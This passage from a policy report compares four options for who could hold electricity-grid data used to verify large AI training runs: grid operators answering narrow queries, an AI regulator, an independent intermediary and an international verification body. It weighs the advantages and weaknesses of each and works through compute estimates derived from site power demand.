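Who holds the data affects most of these objections. The option of international verification comes from the treaty literature, although Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run it. The other three options in the table are this report's own analysis, based on existing rules and parts of published proposals.

| Holder | What it would receive | Main advantage | Main weakness | Origin |
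|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid bodies that answer narrow queries | No new data | Sensitive records stay where they are | Cannot identify tenants or confirm training | Analysis |
| AI regulator | Registrations and demand data | Can compare them with AI companies' own reports | Owners may become less open with grid operators | Analysis |
| Independent intermediary | Detailed recordings | Can analyze them without showing them to the regulator | Needs funding, legal authority and the trust of both sides | Analysis, using Baker and colleagues' idea of confidential analysis |
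| International verification body | Whatever a treaty provides | Could reassure other countries | Cannot assume that a country's own grid data are genuine | Treaty literature |

Having grid bodies answer narrow queries would require the fewest changes. An AI agency might ask ERCOT whether a site's demand averaged more than 75 MW in any 30-day period. A site with Blackwell chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at that level. ERCOT could answer yes or no from ordinary telemetry, without revealing the site's schedule or equipment. ERCOT would still need legal permission to answer, and the agency could use a "yes" only to decide where to look further.

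An AI regulator could make better use of the data because it would also have companies' declarations. Suppose an AI company reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations at a site that averaged 150 MW for 60 days. Under the Blackwell assumptions, the site could have performed about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so the reported run would account for about 13% of that. The rest may be inference or other tenants' work, and the regulator could ask the company and its landlord to explain the difference. However, owners would know that what they told a grid operator might reach the regulator.

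An independent intermediary, such as a national laboratory, could analyze phasor recordings and report only whether they contain a cycle like those produced by AI training. ERCOT's agreements with research partners could be a model, though they cover only ERCOT's own research. The intermediary could start with sites whose operators volunteer, where it could check its results against what the chips were doing.

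An intermediary could also separate analysis from enforcement. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. An intermediary that cannot impose penalties would fit that approach, but a company might still have to trust it with records that reveal the timing of its most valuable projects.

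**An international verification body** would have the least use for NERC's and ERCOT's records. Governments would have little reason to trust data from instruments that belong to another country's utilities or data centers. Parshall limits his conclusions to domestic monitoring, where the overseer can trust the measurements. An international body would probably need its own tamper-resistant meters, or devices that all parties had inspected. It could still compare those readings with a utility's records, and a large discrepancy would be a reason to inspect the site.
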